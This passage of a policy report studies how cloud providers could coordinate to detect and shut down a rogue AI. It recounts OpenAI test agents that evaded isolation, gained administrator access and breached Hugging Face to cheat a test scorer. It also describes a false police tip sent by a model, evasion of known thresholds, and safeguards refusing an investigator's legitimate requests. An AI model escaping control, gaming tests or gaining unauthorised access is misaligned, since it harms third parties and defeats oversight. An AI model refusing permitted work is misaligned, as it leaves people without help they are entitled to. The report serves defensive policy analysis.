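AI developers face many of the same risks, and some incidents in 2026 took months to become public. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics in June, and that Australia's prime minister disclosed this on 23 September. OpenAI later apologised for notifying Australia late, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). On 18 July, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false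 tip about a murder. Anthropic disclosed this 83 days later, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). A rogue AI could use such delays whatever their cause. They don't prove that either company was hiding anything, because it can take weeks to find one agent's actions among millions of records.

A provider may also own part of the rogue AI's developer or supply its processors. Amazon does both with Anthropic. If one of Anthropic's models went rogue, a public warning could lower the value of Amazon's investment and harm one of its largest customers. The relationship could also help, since Amazon's staff would know whom to call at Anthropic.

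### Why the recipient may doubt the warning

The recipient's most obvious worry is a false alarm. Suppose Google receives a signature that wrongly matches one ordinary account in a thousand. If Google checks 100,000 accounts and the AI controls one of them, Google will find about 100 innocent matches and one real one, and could not justify suspending them all. If the signature wrongly matches only one ordinary account in a million, a match is about 91% likely to be the AI. Google needs to know the error rate, but the sender may not have measured it, or may not want to explain how its detection works.

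A recipient may also suspect that a warning serves the sender's business. If Amazon warns that a neocloud's biggest customer looks like a front for a rogue AI, and the neocloud suspends that customer, the customer will need a new provider and might choose Amazon.

A warning can be true even when it serves the interests of the company that gives it. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its models' abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges, and called the copying a threat to national security. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*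 (2026) supported the accusation and extended it to other companies, including Alibaba.

If an American company later warned Alibaba about a rogue AI on its cloud, Alibaba might remember the accusation and question the sender's motives. Evidence such as account records could show whether the warning was true, but that is the information a sender is most reluctant to give a rival.

### When everyone waits for everyone else

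Even providers that believe the warning may hesitate to act together. Suppose they are planning a simultaneous cutoff. A provider that acts gains 10 if all the others act too, but loses 5 if any of them doesn't, because it has turned customers away and revealed its plan to the AI for nothing. A provider that waits gets 0.

If p is the probability that all the others act, acting is worth

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5.

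This is positive only if p is greater than one third. In a group of N companies, suppose each of the others acts independently with probability r. The chance that they all act is r^(N−1), so a company should act only if

r > (1/3)^(1/(N−1)).

The table shows this threshold, along with the lower one that would apply if a failed attempt cost 1 instead of 5.

| Number of companies | Confidence needed in each of the others | If a failed attempt costs only 1 |
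|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The economist Amartya Sen called this kind of situation an assurance problem. Each company would rather act if the rest do, so unlike in free riding, none gains by leaving the work to others. But if they all doubt one another, they all wait, and each takes the others' waiting as proof that its doubts were right. The large groups in the minimum-effort experiments probably got stuck for the same reason.

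A small group needs less trust to act together, but its members don't trust each other just because they are few. Four rivals will all wait if each thinks the others are 60% likely to act, while twenty companies that have practised together for years and are 95% sure of each other will all act.

A provider may doubt the others' competence as well as their willingness. Suppose, as before, that a provider that intends to act succeeds in time only 95% of the time. In a group of four, a company will still act if it thinks each of the others is at least 73% likely to be willing. In a group of twenty, it has to be more than 99% sure of each, because the risk of ordinary mistakes by the other nineteen is already almost enough to deter it. Providers in a large group would therefore have to become more reliable before they would act with more than slight doubt about each other's willingness.

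Reducing the cost of a failed attempt helps small groups most. If insurance or a government fund covered most of the loss, the threshold would fall from 0.69 to 0.45 for four companies, but only from 0.94 to 0.88 for twenty.

Providers could also act one after another, so that later ones can see what earlier ones did. Once two companies out of four have acted, each of the remaining two needs only 33% confidence that the other will act. But one company has to go first, and the AI could start moving as soon as it noticed the first shutdown. It might be better for each company to tell a trusted coordinator when it is ready, with the shutdown order sent only after all have confirmed. A company that isn't ready would then delay the cutoff rather than make it fail. The coordinator would need legal protection, since this amounts to an agreement between competitors.

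The assurance problem arises only when a measure isn't worthwhile unless every provider joins in, such as closing a whole section of a data centre to deny the AI the last place it can run. It doesn't arise when acting alone is worthwhile, as when a provider closes an account paid for with a stolen card.

### What research on security sharing found

Economists studied these incentives when the US government began encouraging companies to exchange information about hackers. *Sharing information on computer systems security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models companies that learn from each other's security spending. In the model, sharing lets a company reach the same level of security for less money. But each company does best if it receives information and gives none back, so without extra incentives the companies stop sharing and spend too little on security.

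*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two companies that compete on price. In the model, sharing is more valuable when customers can easily switch between the companies' products, and larger firms benefit more. This suggests that Amazon, Microsoft and Google could gain a great deal from sharing even though they compete for the same customers. But the result is theoretical, and it assumes that companies know what sharing is worth to them. A security manager who has found a suspicious account and has a worried lawyer to consult doesn't know that.

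In 2016, the Department of Homeland Security began Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service through which companies and government agencies automatically exchange signs of attacks, such as malicious internet addresses. An audit by the department's inspector general, *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act in Calendar Years 2017 and 2018* (2020), found that few participants contributed information and that much of the information shared lacked the context participants needed to act on it.

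According to the inspector general's *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024), the number of participants in the programme fell by more than half between 2020 and 2022, and the number of indicators they shared fell by more than 90%. Much of the drop in indicators came from one federal agency that stopped contributing because of security concerns. Like the privileged groups in Olson's theory, the programme had depended heavily on a single large contributor, and it had no replacement when that agency left.

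Throughout those years, the 2015 Act protected companies that shared information, so legal protection was not enough to keep them sharing. They may also have stopped because the information wasn't very useful, or because they had better private channels.

### The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

Companies have sometimes created a separate organisation to make sharing information safer. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017 to stop terrorists from posting the same material on one site after another.

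GIFCT members share hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files. A company that finds a terrorist video adds its hash to a common database, and the other members can check new uploads against it. They don't receive the video or need to know who posted it, so the sender reveals little about its users. Each member decides under its own rules whether to remove a match, so it doesn't have to rely on the sender's judgement. GIFCT (2019) reports that the database reached 100,000 unique hashes in 2018 and exceeded 200,000 by mid-2019.

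In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million during upload, but the other 300,000 had already appeared on the site. People kept altering the video, which changed its fingerprint, or hash, just as a rogue AI could alter its weights. *Platform companies unveil details on extremist content* (Wright, 2019) reports that the shared database eventually held over 1,000 hashes of material related to the attack.

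After Christchurch, the members agreed on a procedure for the worst cases. GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* applies when four conditions are met: there has been a real terrorist attack or other mass violence, an attacker or accomplice has recorded or streamed it, the video shows murder or attempted murder, and it is spreading on members' platforms or seems certain to. Once GIFCT's operating board declares that the conditions are met, members share hashes of the video and related material. A review follows every activation.

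Fixed conditions reduce the suspicion that a warning serves one company's interests, because nobody has to ask why the sender considers the event serious. They also keep members from tiring of alarms. GIFCT's *Debrief on Buffalo, New York CIP Activation* (2022) reports that members had communicated about more than 270 violent events by June 2022. Only the attacks in Halle, Glendale and Buffalo had reached the highest of the three response levels, according to New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*.

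The protocol did not keep video of the Buffalo attack from spreading. On 14 May 2022, a gunman began shooting people at a supermarket at about 2:30 p.m. and streamed it on Twitch, Amazon's video site. Twitch cut off the stream within two minutes, and GIFCT activated the protocol at 4:52 p.m., according to GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol Activated in Response to Shooting in Buffalo, New York* (2022). But somebody had saved a copy, and the Washington Post's *Only 22 saw the Buffalo shooting live. Millions have seen it since* (2022) reports that one upload to Streamable, a smaller video site, received more than three million views before the site removed it.

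The largest platforms had an agreed procedure and used it within hours, but the video still reached millions of people through a single site. GIFCT's counts of hashes and incidents measure its members' activity, not how many more people would have seen the videos without GIFCT, which nobody can observe directly.

In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar evelyn douek criticised "content cartels", her term for arrangements in which platforms jointly decide what to remove without adequate outside oversight. If one company wrongly deletes a video, its owner can post it elsewhere, but when several companies rely on the same database, the mistake is repeated on each site and it is hard to find out who made it. Small platforms may also adopt the largest companies' judgements because they can't afford to make their own. She accepted that companies sometimes need to cooperate, but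 argued that cooperation can make their decisions look more legitimate than they are.

GIFCT's later development gives her some support. The database originally covered material from groups and people on a United Nations sanctions list. According to GIFCT, members widened it in 2019 to include videos made by attackers, and again after a review in 2021. Yet GIFCT first checked the quality of a sample of the hashes only in 2022 (GIFCT, 2022). It has since commissioned outside researchers to recommend ways to make the database more accurate and open, and planned to carry out their recommendations during 2025, according to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*.

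A shared list of suspected rogue-AI accounts would need such checks from the start. Wrongly removing a video silences someone, which is serious, but wrongly suspending a company's servers at three cloud providers could put it out of business. The company's owner would need to know which provider had listed the account. Participating in GIFCT is also less demanding than joining a cutoff would be, because a platform benefits from removing a video even if other sites keep it.

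### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members therefore include four of the five largest owners of AI processors, all but Oracle. In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in AI models, threats to the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives "model autonomy" as one example of such a capability, so a developer could use the agreement to tell Amazon and Google that a new model was able to copy itself.

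The agreement is voluntary and doesn't appear to require members to share any particular information. Recipients may use what they receive to improve their defences, test models or prepare for incidents, but only for safety and security purposes. This restriction reduces the sender's fear that a rival will profit from its trade secrets. The Forum has also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

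In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, safety procedures and collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. They had also used the arrangement to develop guidance on prompts that could help with either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum, which its members fund, says the sharing led to concrete improvements, but it hasn't published figures that would let outsiders check this.

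The Forum's best-known use is to combat distillation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report, cites unnamed sources saying that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect and stop distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. The companies had a strong private reason to cooperate. US officials reportedly estimated that distillation was costing American developers billions of dollars in profit a year.

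This case resembles a search for a rogue AI that rents a few processors from each of ten clouds, because only companies that compared their records would see the whole pattern. The 24,000 accounts that Anthropic found averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many of them could have looked like ordinary customers. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, the Chinese companies also spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection at any one of them, and switched automatically to another route when someone blocked them.

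But even with billions of dollars at stake, the sharing remained limited. The sources in the Bloomberg report blamed uncertainty about antitrust law. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, given to Congress in June, the Forum's director also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when information they volunteer to the government might become public (Meserole, 2026). He advised sharing a few important findings instead of a large volume of data, which would avoid one of the weaknesses that auditors found in the government's automated programme.

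The Forum isn't set up to run a joint cutoff. In its May 2026 brief, it expects the affected developer to lead the response to an incident, with help from lawyers, technical consultants and sometimes the government. The brief doesn't mention the companies whose data centres might be running the escaped copies. Some of those companies are members, but the Google staff who exchange jailbreaks with other members may not be able to close a cloud account. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other AI developers, but including Oracle and the neoclouds would do more to help find the processors a rogue AI is using.

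### The August letter

On 27 August 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and over 100 other organisations published a letter on defending against cyberattacks that use AI. OODA Loop's *We have a limited window* counts 116 signatories. The letter appeared shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*).

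OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks every organisation to make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders and fix its worst weaknesses. It asks cybersecurity companies and their technology partners to share threat information and tested response plans, and to measure how quickly they contain attacks. It also asks governments to pay for the defence of hospitals, water companies and other essential services. Leading AI developers are asked to provide money, training and access to their models, and to make sure people can trace AI agents' actions to whoever is responsible for them.

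All of this would be useful against a rogue AI, especially traceable agents. But the letter contains no commitments. It includes no deadline or sum of money, and it doesn't specify which company will warn which others or how soon. It never mentions cutting off an AI's computing power. It also calls for wider use of defensive AI, which several of the signatories sell.

Signing a letter like this doesn't solve the assurance problem, because signing is easy both for a company that fully intends to join a cutoff and for one that plans to wait and see. Rivals would learn more from a commitment that an unwilling company would find burdensome, such as putting engineers on a joint emergency rota or letting outsiders publish the results of its drills.

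EU law already required the reporting that the letter calls for, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership*. Under the NIS2 directive, for example, a cloud company must send an early warning to a national authority or emergency team within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. This makes it harder for a company to stay silent out of embarrassment. However, the warning goes to the authorities, and a competitor can't use it to find the next copy of the AI until they pass it on.

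### Amazon's reported warning about Fable 5

An episode in June 2026 is rare evidence of how a provider acts when it finds a problem with a developer it has invested in. Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was among several technology leaders who told senior US officials about security risks in Anthropic's newest models, according to an unnamed source quoted in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone.

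*Amazon habría alertado al gobierno de EE. UU. sobre riesgos* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal account. While testing Fable 5, Amazon's researchers obtained information that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and Jassy raised this with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and others. Amazon didn't confirm the conversations but said that government agencies often ask technology companies for advice on security risks.

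The two sides also disagree about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. Income Magazine's *Amazon şi-a exprimat îngrijorarea faţă de modelele AI ale Anthropic* reports Anthropic's reply that the method revealed only minor software weaknesses that other publicly available models could also find.

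If the reports are right, Amazon gave the warning despite having invested in Anthropic. The warning also hurt Amazon's business, because its cloud customers lost access to the models. Rivals tend to believe a warning more readily when it harms the sender. But Amazon develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's, so an observer could still suspect a commercial motive.

The reported warning was about people misusing a model, and neither model had escaped its developer's control. The warning went to the government, which could give Anthropic an order, whereas Google or Microsoft could have ignored a warning sent to them. Amazon didn't commit to any further action, and the government's order applied only to Anthropic.

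Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers this kind of flaw, so Amazon could have reported it to Anthropic through the Forum and may well have done so. But other developers will have noticed that Anthropic lost two products within days of Amazon's reported conversation with officials. Some may give their cloud providers fewer chances to test new models, which would make it harder for those providers to recognise a model that later went rogue.

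## Can companies approve a shutdown quickly enough?

Even a provider that believes a warning and trusts its rivals needs permission from its own managers before it cuts off a large customer. Its response time has five parts:

response time = detection + verification + internal approval + warning others + execution

Detection lasts from the AI's first activity until an alert reaches a person. During verification, staff work out whether the alert is real. Managers and lawyers then decide what to do, the company warns other providers, and engineers cut off the machines. The order can vary. A company saves everyone time if it warns others before its own managers have decided. Most of the delay tends to come before the cutoff, since cutting off a known set of machines may take only minutes.

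### Waiting for the last company to agree

A simultaneous cutoff can't start until the slowest company has approved it. Suppose each company takes six hours on average, independently of the others, and its approval is equally likely to arrive in any minute, however long it has already been pending. Statisticians call this an exponential distribution. With three companies, the first approval takes 2 hours on average, because any of the three can supply it. The second takes another 3 hours and the last another 6, which makes 11 hours in total. For n companies that each take μ hours on average, the average wait for the last approval is

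μ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

| Companies | Average wait for the last approval | Chance that all approve within 12 hours | Time by which all have approved in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 hours | 86% | 18 hours |
| 3 | 11 hours | 65% | 24 hours |
| 5 | 14 hours | 48% | 28 hours |
| 20 | 22 hours | 5% | 36 hours |

Going from three companies to twenty only doubles the average wait, but it leaves almost no chance of getting every approval within 12 hours. If the twenty companies halved their average approval time to three hours, the last approval would arrive after 10.8 hours on average, slightly sooner than with three companies that average six hours each.

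The extra wait comes from variation between companies. If every company took exactly six hours, the last would also take six. Requiring each company to answer within two hours would therefore greatly shorten the wait for a large group, even if the typical company already answers in one. Approval times also aren't fully independent. On a Saturday night, managers are hard to reach at every company, which raises the average time but brings the slowest company closer to the rest.

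### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well agents can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and the agents were not supposed to have internet access. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, though its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part.

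METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents shared a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat. METR didn't examine how OpenAI responded, so most of the times below come from OpenAI's own account.

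The agents fit this report's definition of a rogue AI because they obtained access and computing resources without permission. But nearly all of them ran on machines that OpenAI controlled, and OpenAI could have stopped them there without anyone else's agreement.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

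A week later, the agents crashed an internal store of software packages by overloading it. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had given themselves administrator access to the store. The responders took it offline, rebuilt it and told JFrog, which makes its software, about the flaw. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC).

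At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, agents obtained internal data from one of Hugging Face's production machines. At 16:07 they ran their own commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines. If three companies had begun an average approval process at 16:07, the agents would have gained most of that access before the last company agreed.

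Hugging Face's monitoring system detected the attack by combining many weak signals. But *The agent was cheating on a test*, a summary of Hugging Face's later timeline by the security vendor Anzenna, reports that the system didn't rank the alert as urgent and never paged the on-call staff. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the last action Hugging Face recorded was at 14:14 on 13 July, after its security team had cut off network access. METR found that many of the agents' runs had already ended on 12 July but couldn't determine why, so the attack may have been weakening by then.

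Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had concluded that an autonomous AI system was responsible for it, but didn't know which model it was or whose. It had also told law enforcement.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July. Neither company realised it was talking to the other party in the incident. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about its software store, and its responders began stopping the test runs that evening. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and called Hugging Face to have them cancelled.

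Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them after the attack. It had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies then realized they were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July. If Hugging Face already had the server's address on 17 July, comparing a few technical details that day could have saved three days.

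### Which other companies were involved

One of the outside companies, Modal, was a compute provider. On 9 July the agents took over a program that a customer was running on Modal's platform and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that nobody had broken into the platform itself, and Anzenna writes that neither Modal nor the customer knew what was happening.

Modal was therefore in a position that any compute provider might face with a rogue AI. The account belonged to a real customer, and Modal's own systems were working normally. If Modal had noticed on 9 July and known whom to tell, Hugging Face could have had almost two days' warning.

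The agents also stored files in an account at a company that OpenAI's report calls "Organization 1". OpenAI (2026) said that the agents used four accounts on four services during the incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners. OpenAI could notify them only after it discovered the attack, a week or more after the agents first used some of the accounts.

### Where the time went

| From | To | Delay |
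|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's network alert, 27 June | Agents obtain Hugging Face data, 11 July | 14 days |
| Agents obtain Hugging Face data, 11 July | Their last recorded action there, 13 July | 58 hours |
| Last recorded action, 13 July | OpenAI's next alert, 19 July | 5.9 days |
| OpenAI's alert, 12:03 on 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 17:37 | 5.6 hours |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI finds the link, 20 July | 4 days |
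| OpenAI finds the link, 20 July | OpenAI shuts down the last copy it identified, 29 July | 9 days |

Detection and attribution took days. Verification and approval together took less than six hours on 19 July, though OpenAI's timeline doesn't show how long each took. The agents still expanded their access during those hours. At 14:43 they used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. By 16:00 they controlled an underlying machine, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account.

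They had regained administrator access with material that other agents had left behind in the earlier attack. OpenAI hadn't noticed that attack for six days, and the delay made the next one easier.

Hugging Face also lost time on verification. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, and reconstructed the events in hours rather than the days this usually takes. A compute provider that plans to use AI to investigate a rogue AI should check beforehand that the model won't refuse its requests.

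Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, puts the delay between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation at about ten days. OpenAI says it discovered the link on 20 July and told Hugging Face the same day, so there is little sign that it withheld this for the whole period. The delay came mostly from OpenAI not knowing about the link.

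The most damaging decision was probably made on 27 June, when the on-call staff looked into the alert and let the run continue. They decided quickly, and faster approval wouldn't have helped because nobody was asking for permission to stop the run.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff aren't sure whether an alert is a false alarm. Its August report describes monitors that read a model's written reasoning, check its actions, and are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page responders at any hour, and the responders may end the experiment themselves. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

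If both targets are met, a serious alert leads to a pause within about an hour, compared with 5.6 hours on 19 July. OpenAI is also working on a system to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page, and on tools that would halt every run of a particular test or agent across the company.

Under the rule, staff need a reason to continue instead of a reason to stop. But the rule might not have changed the decision on 27 June, because staff had found an explanation for the alert and could have called it a false alarm. OpenAI plans to prevent this by listing kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, such as unauthorised communication between agents.

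OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but an attack the designers have already studied is easier to catch than a new one.

Compute providers couldn't simply copy the rule. OpenAI loses some of its own research time when it pauses a test by mistake, but if Amazon pauses a customer's machines by mistake, the customer and everyone who relies on that customer suffer. Some other industries still let people or machines act without asking first, even though their customers face the same risk.

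### Permission in advance in other industries

Pre-authorisation is permission given in advance for named staff or automatic systems to act when stated conditions are met. US stock exchanges use a simple form of it. They halt all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, except near the end of the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The exchanges agreed these "circuit breakers" with their regulator beforehand, so nobody has to decide during a crash whether to halt trading. The circuit breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020.

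A publicly known threshold can also make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market fell through both limits on two of the first four trading days, and critics blamed investors who had rushed to sell before they were locked in. The regulator suspended the mechanism after the fourth day. A rogue AI that knew a provider's thresholds could copy itself elsewhere when it was about to cross one, or stay just below them.

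Supply on an electricity grid has to match demand at every moment. If demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current drops, and automatic switches disconnect some customers when it falls below a set level. Grid operators can also order further cuts without permission from a court or the customers.

In February 2021, extreme cold shut down many power stations in Texas. The grid's frequency stayed dangerously low for more than four minutes. If it had stayed that low for nine minutes, more generators would have disconnected to protect themselves, and the whole grid could have failed. The operator, ERCOT, ordered large power cuts in time.

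But over 4.5 million people lost power, some for days, and federal investigators counted at least 210 deaths, most of them connected with the power cuts. The Supreme Court of Texas later ruled that ERCOT is immune from lawsuits. The utilities had lists of critical customers, such as hospitals, and tried to keep their power on. Many gas facilities weren't on the lists, so the cuts also reduced the supply of fuel to power stations. A similar list for compute providers would have to include the less visible services that hospitals and emergency lines depend on.

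Colonial Pipeline carried almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, later told the Senate that any employee who saw a risk had the authority to stop work. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a company computer. A supervisor ordered a shutdown, which took about 15 minutes, and the entire pipeline had stopped by 6:10.

The attackers had encrypted business computers. Colonial had no proof that they could reach the pipeline's controls, but it stopped the pipeline in case they could. It didn't begin restarting it until five days later, when many petrol stations had already run dry. The US pipeline regulator later proposed a fine of almost $1 million, partly because the company hadn't planned properly for a manual restart.

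| Case | Who may act | Trigger | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock exchanges | The exchanges, automatically | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% | Investors who can't trade |
| Power grids | Automatic switches and grid operators | Low frequency or too little supply | Customers without power |
| Colonial Pipeline | Employees | A risk they judge serious enough | The company and fuel buyers |
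| OpenAI's tests | Responders, later also automatic systems | An alert they can't dismiss in 30 minutes | OpenAI |

A provider could combine these approaches. An automatic system might isolate a few machines after a clear technical match, while an engineer would need to judge an unusual case. The exchanges and grids can act on a share index or a frequency, which anyone can check, but a provider would have to conclude that a customer is a rogue AI, and could be wrong.

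### The cost of stopping too soon

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. Parametrix, a company that models outages for insurers, estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, including $1.9 billion in healthcare and $1.15 billion in banking. Researchers in San Diego found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined, although CrowdStrike disputed their method. The update was meant to protect these customers, as a shutdown of a supposed rogue AI would be.

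An outage at a single cloud region costs less. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, shops and government websites for about 15 hours. Parametrix estimated that US companies lost between $500 million and $650 million. The estimate came from a model, not from the companies' accounts, and excluded losses abroad.

Suppose that shutting down a region costs C = $600 million, whether or not the threat is real. If the threat is real, which has probability p, the shutdown prevents harm H. Shutting down is then worth its cost when

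p × H > C, or p > C/H.

The table compares this with isolating one customer's machines, at an assumed cost of $1 million.

| Harm prevented | Shut down a region if the threat is at least | Isolate one customer if it is at least |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million | 100% likely | 0.17% likely |
| $1 billion | 60% likely | 0.1% likely |
| $6 billion | 10% likely | 0.02% likely |
| $60 billion | 1% likely | 0.002% likely |

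If the shutdown prevents only half of the harm, because some copies of the AI survive elsewhere, the required probabilities double. The calculation would also need to include hospital deaths, both those the shutdown causes and those it prevents.

A provider's managers will probably use a different threshold from society's. Suppose a shutdown that costs society $600 million costs the provider $60 million in refunds and lost customers, while only $60 million of the $6 billion harm would fall on the provider. Shutting down then makes sense for society if the probability of the harm is at least 10%, but for the provider only if the harm is certain. Managers who take twelve hours to approve such a shutdown may therefore be acting in their shareholders' interests.

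There is also a good reason for society to want some delay. Suppose one more hour of checking would settle whether the threat is real. If it is false, which has probability 1 − p, the check avoids an outage costing C. If it is real, the AI does extra damage D during the hour. Acting at once is better only when

p × D > (1 − p) × C.

At a probability of 10%, shutting down a region at once is justified only if an hour's delay would cause at least $5.4 billion of damage. For isolating one customer, the threshold is $9 million. At 50%, the thresholds are $600 million and $1 million. This strongly supports pre-authorising narrow measures and keeping a slower decision for wide ones, unless the AI is spreading so fast that an hour's delay could cause billions of dollars of damage.

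A joint arrangement also spreads the effects of a false alarm to every provider. If each of four providers has one false alarm a year, and each alarm automatically stops the suspected customer's machines at all four, there will be four mistaken joint shutdowns a year. Each can also stop the machines the customer keeps as a backup at another provider. Having each provider check the evidence separately reduces this danger but takes time.

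### Could a government order replace an agreement?

If a government ordered every provider to cut off a rogue AI at the same hour, no provider would have to trust its rivals to act, and complying would be much easier to defend under antitrust law than a private agreement. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill numbered H.R. 9917, would create this kind of power, but over different companies. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement. A House draft is dated 13 July, so they hadn't written it in response to the Hugging Face incident.

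Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports on a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a deployed model caused catastrophic harm. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a model. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. A statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office also says the bill applies to "the largest AI developers".

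The penalty would deter a small developer more than a large one. The maximum is almost 15 times the daily revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year (about $1.4 million a day), but only a fifth of the daily revenue of a company that takes in $100 million a day.

The bill does little about an AI that has escaped its developer's control, because only the provider hosting its copies can then shut them down. It might cover Google and Microsoft as developers, but only for their own models, not for what their customers run.

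The emergency power probably wouldn't have applied to the Hugging Face incident either. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI hadn't deployed, and the damage was far from catastrophic. The requirement to be able to shut a model down wouldn't have helped much, since OpenAI already had that ability but didn't know it needed to use it.

Congress could extend the bill to providers. Officials could then order who acts and when, so twenty companies wouldn't have to wait for the slowest of their own approvals. But the companies would have to wait for the order instead, and officials would first have to learn about the AI from one of them. If officials took a day to check the evidence and issue an order, the twenty companies would have been slightly quicker by themselves. An order also wouldn't bind providers in countries that don't recognise it. And if officials issued one by mistake,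 it would stop every covered provider's machines at once.

Opponents have blocked a separate bill in the Senate, so providers that want to act quickly can't count on a new federal power. They have to write their own rules and, if they can, get a government-sponsored agreement to protect them.

### Four providers respond to the same AI

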